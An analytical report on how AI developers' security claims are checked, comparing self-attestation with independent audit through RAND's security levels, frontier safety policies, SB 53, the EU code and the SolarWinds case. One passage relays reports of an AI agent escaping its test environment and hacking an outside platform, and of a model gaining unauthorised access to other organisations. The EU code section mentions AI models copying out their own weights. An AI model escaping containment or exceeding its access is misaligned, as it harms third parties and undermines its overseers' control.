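# Self-attestation and independent audit of AI developers' security

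## Security claims, the people who check them and the attackers in question

Self-attestation and independent audit are the two main ways for an AI developer to back up a claim that its systems are secure. In a self-attestation, the developer declares that it meets a security standard or follows its own security plan. In an independent audit, an outside party examines the developer against stated criteria and issues a report or certificate. Both practices predate the present AI industry, and cloud companies and defence contractors have used them for years with mixed results. In AI they matter most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models (several US state laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations), because foreign governments have strong reasons to steal what those companies make.

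### What a thief would take

The valuable part of an AI model is its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because they carry the result of every expensive input: computing power, data and research. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the layout of the weights, but RAND considered the architecture harder to protect than the weights and thought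 an attacker might infer it from them.

A developer that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy on someone else's hardware, and it cannot recall the copy. By 2024, RAND had counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently.

Stealing a model's weights gives a state a short cut to an expensive technology and lets it use that technology without limits. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) gives some evidence of demand for such short cuts. It accuses six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, to make development faster and cheaper, and says the Chinese government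 was probably aware of it. Distillation uses the ordinary customer interface and produces an imitation, so the advisory is not evidence that anyone has taken weights, though it does suggest that the original models would be valuable to steal. On whether China has the ability to steal them, AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays that US officials suspect hackers tied to China of entering several government systems, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use.

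### Why outsiders cannot see how well the weights are guarded

The absence of publicly known breaches is weak evidence that a developer's security is good. Copying model weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. RAND found that most intrusions by state-grade groups last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts its team interviewed said that the public never learns of the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks.

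Inspecting the defences directly is no easier. A developer that published its network layout, its monitoring rules and the names of the people with access would be helping attackers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that developers have good reason to keep many such details confidential, and add that a layperson could not interpret them. They conclude that publishing more is not enough by itself, and that experts need to examine non-public material and report what they find. Most outside assessments of AI companies so far have relied on public information and publicly available products.

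### Who may vouch for security

The developer knows its own systems best and has the most to gain from a favourable account of them. Its statement takes little effort or money to produce and can cover anything, including details that it would show to nobody else. The statement's reliability depends on what happens to the developer if it is false.

Customers can ask about a developer's security in a questionnaire or negotiate a contractual right to inspect it, and large buyers do get answers this way. But a bank that sends its records to an AI model cares mainly about keeping those records safe. If a foreign intelligence service copies the model's weights, most of the harm falls on people who are not party to the contract, so customers have limited reason to ask how well the weights are protected. A government that buys AI services is an exception, since it has an interest in protecting both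 its records and the weights.

A paid outside firm, such as an accountancy, a certification body or a security-testing company, can examine what customers never see, and the developer usually hires it. Brundage and colleagues observe that when AI companies give assessors access to non-public material, they do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

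A government can compel access and punish refusal, and its intelligence services know things about state attackers that private firms do not. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven US compliance regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, sketches four ways these parties might work together on AI security. In the first, a federal agency sets the standard, inspects in person and runs its own break-in tests. In the second, developers that want federal business must pass a periodic audit by a third-party assessor. In the third, an industry consortium certifies its members after an outside audit. In the fourth, developers regulate themselves with some government help. The study rated the federal standard highest for security and worst for the burden on industry, and self-regulation the reverse. These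 ratings are judgments based on case studies and interviews, and nobody has tried the four designs side by side. Even the strictest design starts with a self-assessment by the developer, so the practical choice is often how much checking to add to a self-attestation.

### Two meanings of "attestation"

The word "attestation" is confusing because it has two very different meanings. In US government software purchasing, it has meant a form that a company officer signs to declare that the company follows certain secure practices. No outsider has to check the claim. Accountants use the word for an engagement in which an independent accountant examines a statement by a company's management and gives an opinion on it. SOC 2 reports, which many cloud companies give their customers, are attestations in the accountants' sense, though they also contain management's own written assertion. A company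 that announces an "attestation" of its security may therefore have signed a form or undergone months of examination. Below, "self-attestation" means the company's own statement, and the accountant's examination counts as an independent audit.

### Three questions about a control

Developers and auditors usually vouch for controls, the specific safeguards that make up a security programme. One can ask three questions about a control such as a rule that two people must approve before anyone can read a model's weights.

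An auditor can check whether the control exists by reading the policy, looking at the access system's configuration and watching an engineer try to open the files alone.

To check whether a control operated over a period, the auditor needs records. She might sample the log of every access from the past six months and look for two approvals on each sampled entry. A control that existed on the day of the visit can fail this test, for instance because engineers switched it off during a busy week in March.

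The log cannot show whether the control would stop a given attacker. An intruder who controls both approvers' laptops leaves a perfect record, and one who exploits a flaw in the approval software leaves none. An intruder can also avoid the control altogether. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security in which the thief takes a second, less protected copy of the weights.

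Together, the answers about existence and operation establish that a control is present. The answer about stopping an attacker concerns resistance, which is a property of the whole system and can be assessed only against a named attacker. Resistance is also a matter of probability and depends on the number of attempts. If each of twenty independent attempts has a one-in-twenty chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. How far evidence of presence can support a claim of resistance is discussed later, after a way to name the attacker has been set out.

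### RAND's attackers and security levels

The usual terms for classes of attack and levels of security come from *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reprints the definitions. The budgets in the definitions are upper limits for one operation.

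| Attacker class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | SL1: can likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2: can likely thwart most |
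| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4: standard operations of leading cyber powers | 100 people with skills from hacking to human intelligence, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4: can likely thwart most |
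| OC5: top-priority operations of the leading cyber powers | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most |

State-level attackers, meaning government services and the groups that work for them, occupy the bottom two rows. OC4 covers routine operations, of which the leading countries can each carry out more than 100 a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that a leading state wants most, with ten times the people and a hundred times the money of OC4. A developer that reached SL4 would thus be able to defend against a foreign intelligence service's routine operations, but perhaps not against its top-priority ones. The budgets also understate a state's resources, since they leave out tools and access that it has already paid for.

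The RAND team built the levels from expert opinion, interviewing 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-in. Experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. As a rule, the team put a defence against an attack in the lowest level whose matching class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

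Each level therefore has two parts that are easy to confuse. The definition describes resistance to attack, and the "benchmark" lists the controls that experts thought a system of that strength would need at a minimum. The lists are cumulative and become severe. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight. SL4 also includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. This is meant to slow theft, since frontier weights run to terabytes and a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to get out at one megabyte per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work. SL5, which RAND considered not yet achievable in 2024, adds a completely isolated network for storage.

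RAND's benchmarks include existing compliance schemes, but each is only one item on a long list. SL3 includes the security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, which the US applies to defence contractors, and SL4 includes the strictest tier of FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services. By RAND's standards, a developer could therefore meet either scheme's requirements and still be well short of the level that includes it.

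RAND warned against treating its list of benchmarks as something an auditor could simply certify a developer against, calling it neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 list was enough against every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Two competent assessors with full access could therefore disagree about whether the same company had reached SL4.

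The scale has changed little since. A June 2024 revision corrected formatting and added to an appendix. The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same five attacker classes to research secrets, with a separate set of levels, and presents this as an extension of the weight framework, not a replacement. Outside RAND, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The attackers who fall into each class may have changed, however. RAND defined the classes by what a given number of skilled people could do, so a small group whose AI tools let it work like a hundred specialists belongs closer to OC4 than its headcount alone would place it.

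*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 dispute over where the two companies stood on this scale. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that both were at or just below SL3, which is enough to protect against criminals but not states. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. The objection is fair, but it leaves the public to choose between assessors who lacked that access and a company with an interest in the result.

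### The cases ahead

The developers' own declarations come first because they are the claims that need checking. Most of the cases come from outside AI, where the record is longer. SolarWinds, a software supplier through which Russian intelligence reached US agencies, is included because the US government later asked its suppliers to sign a self-attestation form. SOC 2 and ISO 27001, an international security certificate, are the audits that a technology company is most likely to have already. FedRAMP, a government-run scheme, is considered alongside the 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud, which was the work of a state-level attacker. The US defence department let its contractors score themselves before it turned to outside assessors, which allows a comparison of the two methods within one industry. Penetration tests and red-team exercises are included because they involve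 actual attacks. The cases of California, Illinois and the White House accord of September 2026 return to AI developers and to whether anyone can oblige them to let an auditor in.

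## What frontier developers declare about their own security

Most leading AI developers describe their security in a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how a company manages catastrophic risk. Companies began publishing these voluntarily in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen promised to do so. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a US non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. All but one, from the South Korean company Naver, included measures to protect model weights.

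The frameworks mostly tie security to what a model can do. The developer tests a new model for abilities such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and promises to guard the weights against more skilled thieves as those abilities grow. A framework therefore mixes claims about today's defences with promises about defences for future models.

### The attackers each company has in mind

OpenAI's 2025 framework set a "High" security standard and left a stricter "Critical" one for later. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, pointed out that OpenAI had not said which attackers the High standard was meant to stop. The blog put the standard at about SL2 on RAND's scale, or slightly better, but found the wording too vague to tell whether a company met it. OpenAI also promised to publish summaries of findings from internal and independent audits, which would help,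 but AI Lab Watch says OpenAI had ignored similar commitments before.

Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels, so a reader can at least look up which attackers each level is meant to withstand. It recommended levels from SL2 to SL4, one below RAND's highest, and reserved SL4 for models that could carry out AI research with almost no human involvement. It described the levels as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what other companies did.

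Anthropic was the most explicit about which attackers it did not expect to stop. It promised strong protection against most attackers, including criminal gangs and corporate spies, under its ASL-3 Security Standard (AI Safety Level 3 on the company's own scale). The standard excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and insiders who can request access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic said its next standard, ASL-4, would protect against state-level attackers, but left the details for later.

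In these policies, no company claimed that its existing defences would stop a foreign intelligence service that specifically targeted it. Meta and xAI are also among the eleven companies on METR's list, but to be listed a company needs only a framework that includes some protection for model weights, whatever attacker it has in mind.

AI Lab Watch's main objection to the promises is that a company that starts work on SL5 only when a model crosses the threshold will be late. Drawing on conversations with security specialists, it argues that SL5 would probably take at least a couple of years to build, and that spending more would hardly shorten the wait. It also predicts that companies will drop expensive security plans under competitive pressure, which the policies allow.

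Anthropic has since reorganised its policy. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and centres on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and a series of risk reports, with rules for redacting the reports and having outsiders review them. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the companies' defences, credits the roadmap with showing publicly how far Anthropic's security is from where the company wants it to be in about a year, but finds that most developers still give few specifics about how they would secure their higher-risk models.

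### One claim, checked from outside

Anthropic's claim to meet its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard is specific enough to examine. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 and announced in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had put the standard in place. Anthropic set its own test, which was whether the weights were "highly protected against non-state attackers", and its own staff judged whether it had passed.

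Anthropic publishes the standard and a changelog of its revisions. The entry for 14 May 2025, the month of the release, describes a "minor revision" to a footnote. Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so the standard no longer covered a skilled employee stealing for personal profit or an unskilled one working for a foreign government.

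AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the older wording in time. The dates are equally consistent with the company only wanting to clear up an ambiguity before the release. The blog's more important criticism is that the exception probably covers many employees, and that an attacker who can hack one of them gains all of that person's access. Whether this defeats the claim depends on what a single hijacked account can do. If a second person must approve every request to read the weights, one account may not be enough. Outsiders cannot find out how many people the exception covers or what each of them could do alone.

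According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes two controls that resemble items on RAND's SL4 list. One is binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only approved programs. The other limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. RAND's list calls for hardware to enforce that limit, but Anthropic enforces it in the network, where an intruder who takes over the network equipment might be able to lift it. Anthropic gives more detail here than most developers do, enough for an expert to criticise the design.

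The expert has only Anthropic's word that the controls are in use and strong enough. She has no records of how they have operated, and she cannot see whether the limit applies to every machine that holds a copy of the weights, whether engineers have exemptions, or whether anyone switched it off during a large transfer. She also cannot see which attacks Anthropic tried before it concluded that the weights were "highly protected", or which of them worked.

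### Lapses in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three public security lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. In March, a misconfigured website content management system revealed information about Mythos Preview, a then unreleased model. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to a limited set of users, an unauthorised group reached the model through access the company had given to an outside contractor.

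None of the three incidents was a reported theft of weights. A mistake on a website is also weak evidence about the security of the machines that store the weights, because a careful company guards those machines separately. The essay nevertheless treats the incidents as a sign of low baseline security, and the contractor case partly supports that view. The group used a restricted model through a third party's access, a route that a company could easily leave out when it describes its own internal controls.

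The essay rates the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is close to RAND's assessments. Anthropic disputed those assessments in December on the grounds that the assessors lacked access to its internal systems, but readers of Anthropic's own declarations lack that access too.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews account of two incidents in the summer of 2026 involving AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In that account, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Although the victims were other organisations, the incidents bear on weight security because developers rely on similar isolation to stop a model from copying its own weights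 out.

### California's disclosure law

California now requires such declarations by law. The state enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that meet the 10^26-operation threshold and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a frontier AI framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

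SB 53 sets no standard for developers' security. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for state legislators, explains that developers need only describe whether and how they manage the risks. A developer with weak security can therefore comply by describing it accurately. It does not have to name an attacker, reach one of RAND's levels, or hold a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certificate.

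Under SB 53 a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, so what used to be a voluntary promise becomes an obligation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer has implemented the framework or complies with it, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A security chief who wrongly reports that every copy of the weights is encrypted would probably have a defence if a competent inventory had missed an unencrypted copy, but a weaker one if they had never taken an inventory.

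The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue that brings a company under these duties. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. According to the committee's analysis, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception to meet opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits.

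The Attorney General would first have to learn that a statement was false, and SB 53 sets up no inspections. A developer may redact its published framework to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full version for five years. A case would most likely start with an employee. The law protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General, but late amendments removed that protection for contractors.

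Theft of a model's weights might go unreported under California's SB 53. The law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and secretly used it without causing such harm, the developer would not have to report the theft under that clause.

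### The European code and the regulator behind it

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect those models adequately against theft. Most of these developers use a voluntary code to show that they comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. The code's security terms are in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

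A signatory to the Code must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The goal has to cover outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The Code defines insiders broadly enough to include industrial spies who have joined the staff and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. State attackers are not named in the list. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights should include that threat in its goal, but each developer decides for itself which attackers to expect.

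The Code describes controls in far more detail than SB 53. It calls for a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encryption in storage and in transit, background checks on people who might gain access, and a review of access rights at least every six months. A signatory may substitute another measure if it achieves the same objective. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download.

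The Code calls for regular independent security reviews only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and each company judges its own expertise. Signatories must also carry out frequent red-teaming, or simulated attacks, but their own staff may do it. The rule for testing what a model can do is stricter. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

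The evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. By the time a model goes on the market, the office normally receives a report that states the Security Goal, lists all the security measures and explains how they meet the goal, including how far they match guidance such as RAND's. The company may redact the report only where national security law requires. It must also hand over any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, and further evidence on request. The public gets a summary at most. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone is hurt.

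The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission, the Office can request information, request access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, impose fines and, at the extreme, have a model withdrawn. WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's alert, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

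The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but the AI Office soon moved to formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the news site Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the questions to some of the most advanced developers were above all about how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model. She did not name the companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

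By October it was clear that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the EU's investigation to the summer's agent incidents. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the AI Office acted after it judged that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents.

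### Arguments over self-declaration

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) support disclosure. They note that the companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge and that AI changes so quickly that a premature rule could lock in an ineffective policy. They describe SB 53 as leaving companies to design and disclose their own practices while public bodies check the claims, which produces evidence that can inform later laws. Their argument depends on those public checks, and they say that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

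Developers can also revise their own declarations quickly. Anthropic took its policy from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026, a pace that few standards bodies could match. That speed also allowed Anthropic to narrow a security standard in the same month that it declared it had met the standard.

Secrecy is another reason to prefer declarations, since every outside auditor is one more person who knows the weak points and whose laptop a spy could steal. Courts can also hold a company to a published declaration, provided it is precise. If a company says that two people approve every access to the weights, one log entry with a single approval can prove it wrong. A phrase like "highly protected" is harder to disprove because competent experts could disagree in good faith about what it means. SB 53 penalises both false statements and failure to follow the framework, so a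 cautious company lawyer has reason to prefer the vague phrase.

Critics object that an honest declaration can still describe poor security. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the US advocacy group ARI, contrasts SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it. That version of the RAISE Act required reasonable cybersecurity protections, which gave the state recourse against a company whose protections fell short. ARI also wants federal agencies to be able to set minimum standards and enforce them.

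AI Lab Watch argues that even a company with excellent security has no way to prove it, so its competitors will reasonably suspect it of cutting corners and feel freer to cut their own. In 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all wrote into their policies that they might accept weaker safeguards if rivals did not match theirs. OpenAI said it would first have to "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacked comparable safeguards. For safeguards that protect model weights, the rival's own description could not provide that confirmation.

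## SolarWinds and the US government's software attestation form

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells software that large organisations use to manage their computer networks. From at least October 2018, when it went public, its website carried a "Security Statement" describing how it protected its own systems. Russian intelligence broke into those systems, and a US regulator later compared the statement with staff's internal messages, a comparison outsiders can seldom make.

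### The 2020 compromise

Russian hackers put malicious code into an update of Orion, SolarWinds' main product, and the company unknowingly sent the update to its customers. SolarWinds later estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The hackers then broke into only a small share of them, which Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* reports included dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies. In April 2021 the US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for the attack.

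The first tainted updates went out in March 2020, and the public heard about them in December. In between, two customers noticed suspicious activity involving Orion, but SolarWinds did not trace the activity to its updates. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, discovered the tainted updates while investigating a break-in to its own network.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, guessed that more than 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, a headcount that RAND associates with OC5, the top class on its scale. Microsoft was a victim and had reason to describe the attackers as formidable, so his guess is only weak evidence that the operation was OC5 rather than OC4. In either case, the attacker was much more capable than the criminals most commercial security programmes are designed to stop.

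### The public statement and the private messages

SolarWinds said in its Security Statement that it followed a cybersecurity framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. It also said that it used a secure process for writing software, monitored its network, used strong passwords, and gave employees only the access they needed for their jobs.

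The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. Its complaint quoted a 2018 presentation in which an engineer called the company's remote access "not very secure" and warned that an intruder could do almost anything before anyone noticed. In slides from the same year, Brown described a "very vulnerable state" for critical assets, and in 2019 slides he called access to critical systems "inappropriate". In June 2020, after customers had already received the tainted updates, he wrote that "our backends are not that resilient". SolarWinds denied misleading anyone.

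The SEC picked these quotations to win a lawsuit. Security staff at well-run companies also write alarming slides, often because they want a bigger budget. A general complaint that assets are vulnerable also does not contradict a description of particular controls. The 2019 remark about access is more damaging, because the Security Statement made a specific claim about access.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case and let one part continue.

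| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Security Statement | Kept | The SEC had plausibly alleged that the passages on access and passwords were false |
| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts about security | Dismissed | Too general for an investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings in stock-market filings | Dismissed | They gave investors adequate warning of cyberattacks |
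| The first filing about the attack, in December 2020 | Dismissed | The SEC's criticism relied on hindsight |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The statute concerns financial accounting and does not reach cybersecurity |
| Procedures for passing incidents up to executives | Dismissed | Misjudging two incidents did not show that the procedures were deficient |

The surviving claim never came to trial. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the two sides told the court on 2 July 2025 that they had agreed a settlement in principle, which the SEC's commissioners still had to approve. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the whole case "with prejudice", so it cannot sue again over the same conduct. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision only to "the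 exercise of its discretion". Under the two sides' agreement, *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), neither side paid the other's costs, and the defendants gave up any claims against the SEC. Neither document explains what had changed since July.

### How much the failed allegations excuse

The judge dismissed most of the SEC's allegations, and the SEC abandoned the rest. No court found that SolarWinds or Brown had lied. The judge let the claim about the Security Statement proceed at a stage when he had to assume that the facts the SEC alleged were true, so his ruling establishes only that those facts, if proven, could amount to fraud.

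However, the dismissals do little to show that the statement was accurate. The judge rejected the accounting claim because of how he interpreted a statute, and the claims about press releases and podcasts because the company's boasts were too vague to mislead anyone. Neither ruling required him to decide how well SolarWinds controlled access to its systems, and he let the one claim that depended on that question continue.

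The case shows that litigation is a poor way to find out whether a security claim is true. Five years after the attack became public, even with the company's internal messages in evidence, there was still no finding on whether SolarWinds had limited its employees' access as it said, so the case can't be cited as proof that a company lied about its security. An outside assessor could have checked the access limits in 2019 by comparing a sample of accounts with what each employee's job required.

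Like SB 53, the ruling gives companies a reason to use vague wording. Of everything the SEC challenged, only the document with specific claims about specific controls left SolarWinds exposed to a trial.

### What the government asked suppliers to sign

The federal government dealt with vague security claims by writing the claims itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form* describes the steps. President Biden issued an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds discovery. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, issued memorandum M-22-18. It told agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using their products, and it directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a common form. CISA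 released the final version on 11 March 2024, more than three years after the discovery. CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2024) explains that the form is based on NIST's framework for secure software development.

The form covered how a company makes its software. The signer declared, among other things, that the company built the product in a secure environment, made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and components trustworthy, and used automated tools or something similar to look for vulnerabilities. Chainguard's *SSD Attestation Form* reproduces a draft in which the signer attested that the company "consistently maintained and satisfied" the requirements, and promised to notify every affected agency if that stopped being true.

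The chief executive could sign the form, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *What Does CISA's Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*. Mondaq's reprint of the alert adds that a delegate had to be an employee with authority to bind the company. The form included a warning that wilfully giving false information could be a crime. A supplier that lied to win federal business could also face a civil suit under the False Claims Act, and defence contractors have since settled cases under that law.

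The attestation form was an improvement on a page of a company's website because the government chose the wording and a named person signed it. The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) also describes the use of a "plan of action and milestones", a schedule for fixing the gaps, when a producer could not provide the attestation. Without that option, a supplier with one missing control would have had to choose between losing its customer and signing a false statement.

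According to Wiley's alert, the form did not require a separate attestation for third-party software that a producer built into a larger product. Producers therefore did not have to collect signatures from their suppliers, even though the attack that prompted the form had reached its victims through a supplier.

Instead of having someone at the company sign the form, a producer could tick a box and attach a report from an outside assessor that held FedRAMP certification or had an agency official's written approval. This may have appealed to executives who worried about their own liability. But for most producers a signature cost far less than an assessment and satisfied the same requirement, so the companies most likely to submit an assessment were those that already had a suitable report.

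### A plan to check the forms

By January 2025 the White House had accepted that self-attestation was not enough. Biden's Executive Order 14144 (Federal Register, 2025) noted that some software providers committed to good practices but left well-known, exploitable flaws in their products. It called for "greater assurance" that providers of critical software were doing what they had attested to.

Under the order, suppliers would send CISA their attestations in a machine-readable format, supporting records, and a list of the civilian agencies that used their software. CISA would check that every form was complete and continuously test a sample of the forms against the records. A supplier that failed either check would get a chance to respond. The National Cyber Director, a White House official, would then publish the results, naming the supplier and the software version, and could refer failed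 attestations to the Attorney General.

This design falls between self-attestation and audit. The company still makes the claim and supplies the evidence, but it does not know whether its form will be in the sample. If CISA tested one form in twenty each year, a supplier with a false form would have about a 23 per cent chance of facing a check within five years (1 − 0.95^5), whether or not anyone had hacked the supplier. The check would depend on records the supplier chose to send, so it would probably miss a company whose scanning tool ignored half the code, though it might catch one that had never scanned its code for flaws.

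The order also acknowledged that secure development practices were "not sufficient" against well-resourced and determined state attackers. Suppliers would also have to address how they delivered software and the security of the software itself. On this view, even an accurate form would not have shown that a company could withstand an attack by the SVR.

The plan never took effect. It depended on changes to federal procurement rules, and on 6 June 2025 President Trump's *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) removed the part of Biden's order that contained it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Rapid Reaction* notes that three earlier changes to the procurement rules, meant to give the 2021 order's requirements a firmer basis, were still pending at the time. Trump's order kept NIST's work on guidance for secure development.

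### The end of the mandatory form

The requirement to collect the form ended on 23 January 2026, less than two years after CISA finished writing it. OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), memorandum M-26-05, rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memo. OMB said the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security, and that it ignored the dangers of insecure hardware.

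Agencies may still ask for the form. They may also write contracts that entitle them to a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Each agency must keep an inventory of its software and hardware and set its own assurance policy for both. OMB tells agencies to validate their suppliers' security according to risk, but does not require an outside assessor or specify what counts as validation. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

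OMB's criticism about hardware was fair, because the form did not cover it. Using the same questions for a payroll program and a network-management tool is also likely to waste effort on the first and collect too little information about the second. OMB's word "unproven" is harder to accept at face value, because seven months earlier the same administration had cancelled the testing of a sample of forms, which would have produced the first systematic evidence of how many were true. Nobody can now say whether the form failed, because the government stopped using it before checking any sizeable number of the claims.

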